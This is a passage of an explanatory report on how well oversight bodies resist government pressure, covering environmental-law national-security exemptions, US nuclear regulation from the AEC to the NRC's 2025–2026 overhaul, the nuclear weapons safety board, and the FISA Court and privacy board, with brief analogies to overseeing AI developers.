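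The Endangered Species Act requires far less. Federal agencies may not take actions likely to threaten the survival of a protected species, but a committee of senior officials can grant exemptions. An exemption normally needs a formal hearing, detailed findings and five votes out of seven. Under section 7(j), however, the committee must grant one if the defence secretary finds it "necessary for reasons of national security". The section does not define national security, set an end date or require any evidence.

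In January 2025, President Trump declared an energy emergency and told the committee to meet at least every three months, but it granted no exemptions that year. In March 2026, Hegseth made a finding under section 7(j) for oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, and the committee approved the exemption on 31 March. Section 7(j) had not been used since Congress wrote it in 1978. The Gulf is home to Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain. Environmental groups challenged the exemption in court.

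The Clean Air Act falls between the two. Section 112(i)(4) lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years, and renew the exemption. The president must determine that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption is in the interest of national security, and must report the exemption to Congress.

No president had used this clause before 2025. That March, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to request exemptions by email. In April, Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants from limits the agency had tightened the year before. By the end of the year he had exempted more than 150 facilities, including chemical plants, copper smelters and businesses that sterilize medical equipment. He declared that the technology was unavailable, although the EPA had found in 2024 that most coal plants already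 met the new limit on soot. The agency repealed the tighter coal limits in February 2026, so for those plants the exemption mainly covered the time before the repeal.

### What conditions add

The Clean Air Act's conditions for an exemption did little to restrain the president, although they include most of what a careful drafter would want. The president must sign, the exemption expires, and one of the two findings is a matter of fact that outsiders can check. But the president, who wanted the exemption, also made the finding and can renew the exemption. An order under Britain's section 19 can continue past its expiry date only if someone other than the Treasury agrees.

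Still, opponents could dispute the finding about technology by pointing to plants that were already meeting the limit. Hegseth's finding about the Gulf was much harder to dispute, since section 7(j) requires only that the secretary believe the exemption is necessary. The EU's AI Act requires no finding at all, because it excludes systems used only for national security.

All of these conditions depend on officials following them. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, and since 2022 the notice must also include detailed reasons specific to the case. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's, without the required notice to Congress. The emails cited "changing priorities".

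Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that the president could send the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. Senior senators from both parties had asked Trump to explain the dismissals soon after they happened, but Congress did nothing to reverse them.

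This is strong evidence that a notice rule on its own cannot protect an official from a president willing to ignore it. The rule entitled the inspectors general to 30 more days in office, and the court did not enforce even that. The rule did make the dismissals unlawful, and a judge said so publicly, but by then other people had been doing the inspectors general's jobs for eight months.

The central bank clauses are harder to ignore because the bank has to carry out the order, whereas the White House dismissed the inspectors general without needing their cooperation. A Canadian finance minister who wants lower interest rates needs the bank to lower them, and the law requires it to do so only if the minister issues a written directive that the cabinet has approved. If the minister just telephones the governor and demands a cut, the bank has no duty to comply.

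## Nuclear safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission to 2026

Nuclear regulation is closer to AI oversight than setting interest rates is, because a nuclear regulator decides whether a particular company may build and run a particular reactor. Until 1975, the US nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also promoted nuclear power. Congress then moved regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Since 2024, Congress and the president have pushed that agency to take on some of the promotional role.

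### Three jobs in one agency

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. Congress also gave the government a near monopoly on the technology and did not allow private nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies enter the field and left the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The five commissioners had some legal independence, since a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

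*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), a US government publication, finds that the hurry to build reactors came from fear of falling behind. Forecasts showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but in 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray described a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won the race.

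The AEC's safety role came under strain in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August.

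The AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress only in confidence. On 2 August the AEC approved construction by three votes to one. Murray, who had given the speech about the race, voted against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

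Congress responded in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications. The Detroit plant eventually opened. In October 1966, two pieces of metal that had been installed there to limit the damage from an accident came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Two of the plant's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted, but the public was never in serious danger.

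In 1956 the AEC's own commissioners overrode its safety advisers, because the commission was responsible for the success of the nuclear program as well as its safety. Protecting commissioners from dismissal does not resolve the conflict between those two responsibilities.

### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must pump in more before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s the AEC assumed that if the emergency system failed, the containment building around the reactor would still hold in the radioactive material. The advisory committee doubted that it would do so for the much larger reactors utilities were starting to order, and in 1967 a task force confirmed that a melted core might break through. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems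 that nobody had tested in realistic conditions.

The AEC had little time to consider the risk of loss-of-coolant accidents because reactor orders were rising quickly. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its workload grew by about 600 percent. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to study these accidents, but it diverted money from the project to fast breeder reactors, despite complaints from the regulatory staff and the advisory committee.

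In preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable, though not that real systems would fail. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one, and it differed from a power reactor in many other ways.

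The AEC tried to keep the results from the public while a staff task force studied them. It also withheld information about them from the congressional committee it was legally required to keep "fully and currently informed". According to Walker and Wellock, the timing was awkward because utilities and the same committee were demanding faster licences, opponents were fighting several new plants, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program.

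In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC published interim standards for emergency cooling. The standards would force some plants to run at lower power, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which lasted 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts and led to small but important changes in the standards.

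Opponents asked the AEC to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, and in 1975 a federal appeals court upheld its refusal, according to ELR's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). Later evidence also supported the AEC's engineers. When realistic experiments finally began at the Idaho test reactor in 1978, emergency cooling worked better than assumed in the official calculations.

The AEC could not have known that in 1971. It had hidden evidence that outsiders needed in order to judge the risk themselves. Afterwards, fewer people believed its reassurances, even the correct ones, and this damaged the industry it was trying to protect.

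### The 1974 split

Critics had long argued that the AEC should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, but much of the urgency to split the agency came from the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, speed it up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved the AEC's weapons and research work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

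The NRC has five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party. The 1974 Act kept the AEC's rule on dismissing members. Walker and Wellock consider the NRC's safety decisions less vulnerable to the demands of development than the AEC's, because the NRC made the final decision and had no reactor program of its own. After an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core in 1979, the NRC stopped granting operating licences and did not issue another full-power licence until August 1980.

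The split left several weaknesses:

- The Energy Department and the military could still authorize certain reactors of their own without an NRC licence.
- The NRC's focus on safety rested on ordinary laws, which Congress could change.
- The president chose the chairman and could leave seats empty.
- Only custom kept the White House from reviewing the NRC's rules before they came out.

Since 2024, Congress or the president has used most of these openings.

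### The complaint about slow reviews

The NRC's critics have a serious case that its reviews are slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing its first application for design approval. The NRC received the application at the end of 2016 and did not certify the design until January 2023. It also charges applicants for its staff's time, at about $300 an hour in recent years, so a slow review costs the applicant more.

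According to Trump's order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the NRC, saying it guards against "the most remote risks" and ignores the downsides of doing without nuclear power, such as pollution from other fuels.

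That comparison exaggerates the NRC's responsibility. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, and the NRC granted full-power licences to more than 40 plants in the nine years after August 1980. Licensing the two newer reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years, and building them then took more than ten. Still, counting finished plants leaves out companies that never applied because they expected a long and expensive review. The public also blames regulators far more readily for accidents than for plants that nobody built, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious.

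Many Democrats accepted the complaint. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by large majorities in both parties, and President Biden signed it. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say it would regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The standards for a licence stayed the same, but the NRC now had to consider the harm its caution might do, a concern largely left to others after the Atomic Energy Commission was split in 1974.

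### The 2025 orders

In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. The NRC order justifies reform on national-security grounds, including freeing America from "dependence on geopolitical rivals", and cites the electricity needs of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) described the aim as balancing safety concerns against benefits to the economy and national security. Another order directed the Energy Department to treat some AI data centers at its sites as critical defence facilities.

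The NRC would have to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on extending the life of an existing one within a year. Only a failure by the applicant could pause these deadlines, and caps on the fees the NRC may charge would enforce them. The NRC also had to cut staff, though it could add people to license new reactors. It had to rewrite all its regulations with help from the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team.

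Suppose that in the seventeenth month of a review, a test gives a result as surprising as the one in Idaho. The deadline would still apply because the applicant has done nothing wrong. Waiting for another test would be the most natural response to the new evidence, but it would breach the order. The NRC would have to either refuse the licence or approve it with the question unresolved.

In the order, Trump also told the NRC to reconsider the scientific model behind its radiation limits, calling it unsound. The model assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk, in proportion to its size. In 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model.

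Trump had already ended the custom that protected the NRC's rules from White House review. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for that review. He exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks, which fits Bailey's view that independence is harder to defend when an institution regulates individual firms. In a final rule of October 2026, the NRC lists the February 2025 order among the executive orders it applied.

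### Hanson's dismissal

On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC whose term ran until 2029. It did so by email, without accusing him of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. A spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case involving a member of another commission, was about whether a president may remove such officials over policy.

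No public evidence connects Hanson's removal to a particular reactor, but its effect on the remaining commissioners is clearer. That September, one of them, Bradley Crowell, told senators that the administration could fire him on any given day. Commissioners who believe this may still vote against a licence, but they have to expect that doing so could get them fired.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, rejected this in an interview for *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). He said the NRC followed the administration's general policies, as other agencies did, but "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He added that if a review needed more than 18 months, his staff would take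 longer.

They are partly talking about different decisions. The White House reviews the NRC's rules, but no public evidence shows that it has ordered the NRC to grant a particular licence. However, the rules determine what an applicant has to prove, so a government that shapes them has less need to interfere later. Nieh's promise to take more time is hard to test until the NRC misses a deadline on a reactor that the White House badly wants.

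### Reactors without an NRC licence

A third order from May 2025 used the gap Congress had left in 1974. It told the Energy Department to approve at least three privately developed test reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department could authorize these reactors itself, so the developers did not need an NRC licence. The Army is separately planning small reactors for its bases, under the military's own authority.

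The department also rewrote its safety orders for the program. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had removed hundreds of pages of requirements and shared the new versions with the companies before the public saw them.

The program met its deadline. The Department of Energy announced that the first reactor, Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, reached criticality in June at a national laboratory in Idaho. The second was the Ward 250, which Valar Atomics had moved to Utah by military aircraft, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reported at the start of July that the administration had reached its target with the third, Deployable Energy's Unity. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed within days, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

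At least three of the four reactors ran at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. Such a test checks whether the fuel behaves as the designers predicted, but provides very little information about cooling, the subject of the dispute in the 1970s. The program therefore shows that a government department can approve reactors much faster than the NRC usually has, but not that they would be safe at full power.

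A company that wants to sell electricity from such a design will normally still need an NRC licence. Trump ordered the NRC to consider only new risks, not those the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed. E&E News reported in 2025 that a DOGE official had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" these designs.

The rule the NRC adopted in October 2026 does not go that far. Applicants may use the departments' analyses and test results, but they must show how these satisfy the NRC's own requirements. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The Atomic Energy Act probably helped limit the rule, because it requires the NRC to make its own safety findings before it grants a licence, and an executive order cannot waive that requirement.

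### The position in late 2026

Trump wanted the whole rewrite finished by 23 November 2026, but Nieh said in September that it would continue well into 2027. By mid-November, only a few of the main changes were final.

| Change | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Use of test results from the Energy and Defense Departments | Final rule, October 2026 |
| Faster hearings for people who contest a licence | Final rule, October 2026 |
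| Narrower reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Final rule announced, November 2026 |
| Separate licensing rules for very small reactors | Proposed, May 2026 |
| General overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed, July 2026 |
| New radiation protection rule | Proposed by September 2026 |
| Narrower environmental reviews | Proposed by September 2026 |

The general overhaul is the largest item. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, put the text at 553 pages.

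Two of the final rules affect the channels through which doubts about the AEC reached the public. One covers contested licence hearings, which often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most of them within about a year and the simplest in about six months. Hearings will also begin before the staff completes its technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This saves time, but opponents will have to start arguing before they can read the staff's full findings.

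The NRC's advisory committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other issues that matter for safety. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In 1966, however, the committee's most important warning was about larger versions of a familiar design, a problem that a committee looking only for novelty might have missed. The new rule leaves room for emerging safety issues, but its effect will depend largely on who decides which issues qualify.

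The NRC has also lost experienced people. It had fewer than 3,000 employees at the start of 2025. According to press reports, almost 200 had left by that August and more than 400 by early 2026. At one point, nearly half of its senior managers were in acting roles. Having fewer staff makes the shorter deadlines harder to meet unless the NRC also examines less.

There is no good evidence yet on whether faster reviews have made reactors less safe. No commercial power reactor licensed under the new rules has operated, and serious accidents are so rare that an increase in risk might not be detectable for decades. TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming is the best recent example of a fast review. The NRC's staff finished its safety evaluation in December 2025, after 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commissioners approved construction the following March. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected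 that the staff had put off deciding whether the reactor's containment was adequate until the company applied to operate it. The AEC had done much the same in 1956, when it let the Detroit utilities start building and promised to settle the safety questions later.

A long review does not guarantee safety either. The NRC licensed Three Mile Island more than eight years after the AEC approved its construction, and the accident happened only a year later. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. More time spent on the application would probably not have helped, but having more people study how existing plants were running might have. The loss of experienced staff threatens that work too.

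### The board that can only recommend

At nuclear weapons sites, the Energy Department still both runs the program and judges its safety. In 1988, after years of revelations about contamination and neglected equipment, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch over these sites. The board has five members, and its staff inspects sites such as Los Alamos and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear warheads.

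The board cannot issue orders, impose fines or close a building. It can send the energy secretary a formal recommendation, which it also publishes, and the secretary must publicly accept or reject it. Override procedures for central banks similarly let the government make the final decision but require it to do so openly. The board's process works only if the board can find out what is happening at the sites.

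In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which restricted the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to information and facilities. Officials could withhold documents about decisions still in progress and keep the board out of facilities they considered less hazardous. The order also excluded workers at the sites from its definition of the public, although they would usually be the first people harmed in an accident.

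The board objected and held public hearings. In December 2019, Congress sided with the board in the annual defence bill, which Trump signed. The law gave the board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information, whatever the hazard level, and made clear that its work covers worker safety. The department replaced its order the following year. The board had no power to command the department, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, but it prevailed because it could object publicly and the congressional committees that wrote the defence bill were willing to act.

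That law did not fill the board's seats, and in 2025 the board had only two members, one short of a quorum. Its inspectors can still visit the sites, but a formal recommendation normally requires a board vote. A president can keep the board without a quorum by not nominating new members.

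## Overseers of secret surveillance: the FISA Court and the privacy board

The nuclear weapons board prevailed in 2019 because it could complain publicly about what the Energy Department was hiding. Overseers of secret surveillance can rarely do that. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) approves surveillance in advance, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whole programs afterwards. Both depend on the intelligence agencies for most of what they know, and neither can publish secret findings until the government declassifies them.

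### How the court works

Congress created the FISA Court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), after a Senate investigation found that presidents of both parties had used intelligence agencies against protesters and political opponents. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from sitting federal judges. They serve part-time for up to seven years, cannot serve again, and keep their lifetime posts in the ordinary courts. The president has no say in their selection and cannot dismiss them, so they have more legal independence than the Federal Reserve's governors.

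An agency that wants to watch someone needs the attorney general's approval before it applies to the court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), an application must include:

- the target's identity, if known, or a description
- a sworn statement of the facts that make the agency think the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using the phone line or account in question
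- rules for limiting what the agency collects about Americans
- a description of the information it wants and the kinds of communication it will monitor
- how long the surveillance will last

The judge then decides whether there is probable cause, meaning a good factual reason, to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Normally only the government's lawyers take part, since warning the target would defeat the purpose. Judges also approve police wiretaps without hearing from the target, but a criminal defendant usually learns about the wiretap before trial and can challenge it, while most FISA targets never find out about the surveillance.

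Congress changed this slightly in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance of Americans. The court now keeps a panel of at least five outside advisers with security clearances. It must appoint an adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it decides that doing so is not appropriate. The 2015 law also requires the government to review the court's significant opinions for declassification.

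The advisers have affected at least one important case. In 2018 the FBI asked the court to approve rules that did not require agents to record which of their searches concerned Americans or why they had made them. The advisers opposed the rules, and the court rejected them. The government appealed, lost, and changed the rules. However, the advisers cannot appeal when the court rules against them, and they have to work mostly from facts the government supplies.

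### Few refusals, many changes

From 1979 to 2012 the FISA Court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03 percent. Critics call it a rubber stamp. In letters to senators in 2013, Reggie Walton, its presiding judge, replied that the figures covered only final applications, and that the government often changed or withdrew a draft after learning that a judge would not approve it. His staff counted the changes over three months that year and found that 24.4 percent of applications had changed in substance because of the court's questions or decisions. He added that judges in ordinary courts refused police requests for wiretaps even less often.

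Later statistics support Walton. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, changed 391 of the requested orders, and refused 76 applications in whole or in part. It therefore changed or refused 29 percent, close to his figure. But a shorter time limit counts the same as a major new restriction, and outsiders cannot read the applications to see which was more common. The figures show that the judges read the applications critically, but not whether they refused the ones that mattered most.

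A thorough judge can also approve a bad application if the facts in it are wrong. In 2016 and 2017, four judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, including a failure to tell the court that Page had been an approved CIA contact. The inspector general then checked 25 other applications against the FBI's files and found apparent errors in all of them. The department said very few of these were important. In both reviews, the inspector general found the errors by reading FBI files that judges do not normally see.

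### The program that went round the court

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect phone calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the court's approval, if the agency suspected that someone on the call or email was linked to terrorism. The NSA also collected records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk, including those of Americans whom nobody suspected. These records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

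FISA made it a crime to conduct electronic surveillance without legal authority. It already let the government start surveillance in an emergency and apply to the court afterwards. Bush's lawyers argued that the president's powers as commander-in-chief allowed him to ignore the act in wartime, and later that Congress had authorized the warrantless surveillance program when it voted to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks.

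The administration told the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the program in January 2002, almost four months after it began. It told his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, that May. She was allowed to read a letter defending the program's legality but not to keep a copy. The other judges did not officially learn of the program until 2006. The administration never asked Lamberth or Kollar-Kotelly to approve it, so they had no application to refuse.

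Both judges did try to protect the court's own work by insisting that the Justice Department keep the NSA's information out of normal applications or identify it. Otherwise, a judge might approve surveillance based on evidence the government had obtained illegally. The Washington Post reported in 2006 that a department lawyer had twice warned the presiding judge that these safeguards might have failed.

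Resistance from inside the Justice Department had more effect. In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office that advises the president on the law, began reviewing the program and concluded that parts of it, including the bulk collection of internet records, had no adequate legal basis. Bush renewed the program every few weeks, normally with the attorney general's signature. In March 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign. On 10 March two of Bush's senior aides went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft, who also refused and told them Comey was in charge.

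Bush renewed the program the next day without the department's approval. Comey prepared to resign, as did FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials. After talking to Comey and Mueller, Bush agreed to changes, and within days he ended the bulk collection of internet records.

The president could dismiss any of these officials at will. But they knew about the program, Bush wanted their approval, and a mass resignation eight months before an election would have been hard to explain. The judges were protected from dismissal, but Bush could proceed without them.

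The bulk collection of internet records stopped for only about four months. In July 2004 Kollar-Kotelly read FISA very broadly to approve it under a part of the law that covers devices for recording phone numbers. In 2006 another judge approved the bulk collection of phone records in a similar way. The court regained supervision of both programs by accepting, with limits, most of what the agencies had been doing without it.

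### The laws of 2007 and 2008

The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. James Robertson was the only judge to resign from the court afterward. He left within days, and colleagues told reporters that he did so in protest.

In January 2007 the administration persuaded one of the court's judges to approve the wiretapping too. When the order came up for renewal that spring, a second judge, Roger Vinson, rejected the government's legal theory. He required a judge, rather than the NSA, to find probable cause for the foreign phone numbers and email addresses the agency wanted to monitor. The requirement slowed collection, and the government asked Congress to change the law.

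Congress did so in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, which lasted about six months, and then with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Section 702 of the 2008 act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. Under the older procedure the judge decides whether a particular person is a proper target. Under Section 702 the process is different:

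1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies, write a certification. It describes how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect.
2. The court checks these procedures against the statute and the constitution. It either approves them for up to a year or orders the government to fix them.
3. The government chooses the targets itself and directs companies to hand over their communications.

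Each year the agencies use this procedure to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report. Judges could not have examined each case. When an American emails a target, the agencies collect that email too, and the FBI can later search for the American by name without a warrant.

The 2008 act also protected the companies that had helped with Bush's program from lawsuits. Congress put the surveillance back under the court but removed the requirement that Vinson had tried to enforce. Because Congress acted by public vote, this was a more democratic override than Bush's 2001 order, though the members voting knew little about how the NSA would interpret the law.

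### What the court learned late

The court can enforce its rules only if it finds out that an agency has broken them. In 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking incoming phone records against a list of about 17,800 numbers. The rules allowed this only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. The NSA had assured the court that every number on the list met that standard, but only about 1,900 did. Walton wrote that agents had broken the rules "so frequently and systemically" that this part of the system had never worked. For about six months he made the NSA ask the court before each search, except in emergencies.

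Two years later the government admitted that, under Section 702, the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of messages a year between people who were all inside the United States. Judge John Bates noted that the government had now disclosed a substantial misstatement about a major program three times in less than three years. He found part of the NSA's procedures unconstitutional and approved them only after the agency tightened them.

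In both cases the court made a powerful agency change its practices, and government lawyers themselves reported the problems. But the violations had gone on for years while judges repeatedly approved the programs. An AI overseer that relied on a developer's account of its own tests would be in much the same position, especially if the government classified the results.

### The privacy board

Congress set up the privacy board in 2004, after the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks recommended a body to protect civil liberties. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a 2025 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the board's task as analyzing and reporting on the government's counterterrorism actions. Unlike the FISA Court, the board cannot forbid anything.

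At first the board was part of the White House, and its five members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report to Congress, and Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in protest. That summer Congress made the board an independent agency. It gave members fixed six-year terms, required Senate confirmation, and allowed no more than three members from one party. It also deleted the sentence that let members serve at the president's pleasure, but did not add a rule that they could be removed only for cause.

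Congress gave the new board legal independence, but for long periods the board had too few members to use it. The old board closed in January 2008, and the new one had no members until August 2012, because Bush and then Barack Obama were slow to nominate them and the Senate was slow to confirm them. It got its first full-time chairman in May 2013, days before Snowden's leaks appeared. From early 2017 it again lacked a quorum for more than a year and a half.

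The board's best-known work dates from 2014, when it examined two of the programs Snowden had exposed.

| | Phone records, January 2014 | Section 702, July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA collected | Records of a large share of calls in the United States | The content of foreign targets' communications, including those with Americans |
| Was it legal? | No, by three votes to two | Yes, though some aspects came close to being unreasonable under the constitution |
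| Was it useful? | No case found in which it made a concrete difference to stopping a threat to the country | Yes, including against terrorist plots |
| Main advice | End the program | Keep it, with ten changes |
| What followed | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 | Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024 |

The board can only advise, and its phone records report may have had less influence than it seems. Six days before the report came out, Obama promised to end the program in its existing form, though the board had already briefed him. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the program was illegal, and the law behind it was about to expire. The agencies also had little to lose, since the board had found no case in which the program was decisive.

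The board had less success when the agencies valued the power at stake. In 2023 a majority recommended that the FISA Court approve the FBI's access to Americans' communications collected under Section 702. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed the law for two years with other reforms (Defense One, 2026). Opponents of a warrant argue that it would slow intelligence work as threats from China, Iran and others grow. This argument resembles the race framing used against AI oversight.

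### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democratic members and told them to resign within two days or be dismissed. None resigned, and the White House removed all three. This left the board with one member (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). It needs three for a quorum, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025), which added that the White House had given no reason for the removals.

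Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join the suit (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). LeBlanc and Felten argued in their complaint (Democracy Docket, 2025) that the board could not give Congress candid advice if its members feared dismissal for criticizing the government. They also accused the White House of removing them solely to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress uninformed.

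The case went to Walton, who had led the FISA Court in 2013. On 21 May 2025 he ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. The statute did not mention removal, but he held that Congress had implied that members could be removed only for cause when it made the board independent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, he ordered the government to restore both men to the board.

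The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Three judges found that the government had met the strict test for a stay. They thought it would probably win because the president can fire such officials at will unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The full court declined to reconsider, and the judges then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In that case, the justices gave presidents unlimited power to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.

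In November 2026, 16 months after the stay, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the board. A victory would come too late for Felten, who could have served only until January 2026, but LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

Congress could have written a for-cause removal rule into the 2007 law, as it had for the nuclear regulator. That might have helped LeBlanc and Felten in the lower courts, though it probably would not have protected them from removal after *Slaughter*. As with the nuclear weapons board, empty seats were enough to stop the privacy board from issuing major reports.

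The EU had reason to object because it allows companies to send personal data to the United States under an agreement that relies partly on the board to check American surveillance. A coalition letter published by the Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute that campaigns for surveillance reform, warned that weakening the board made European judges more likely to strike the agreement down. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the agreement, judging it mainly by the circumstances of 2023, when the board still had its members. Foreign pressure has not restored the board's members, although it protected the Reichsbank for a few years in the 1920s.

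### Section 702 after its expiry

The 2024 renewal was due to run out in April 2026. Congress could not agree on a warrant requirement, so it passed two short extensions. The first lasted ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026). The second ran until 12 June, and Senator Ron Wyden let it through in return for a promise about a secret court opinion, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

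A three-year renewal of Section 702 without a warrant requirement seemed possible until early June, when Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte remained Trump's choice. The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

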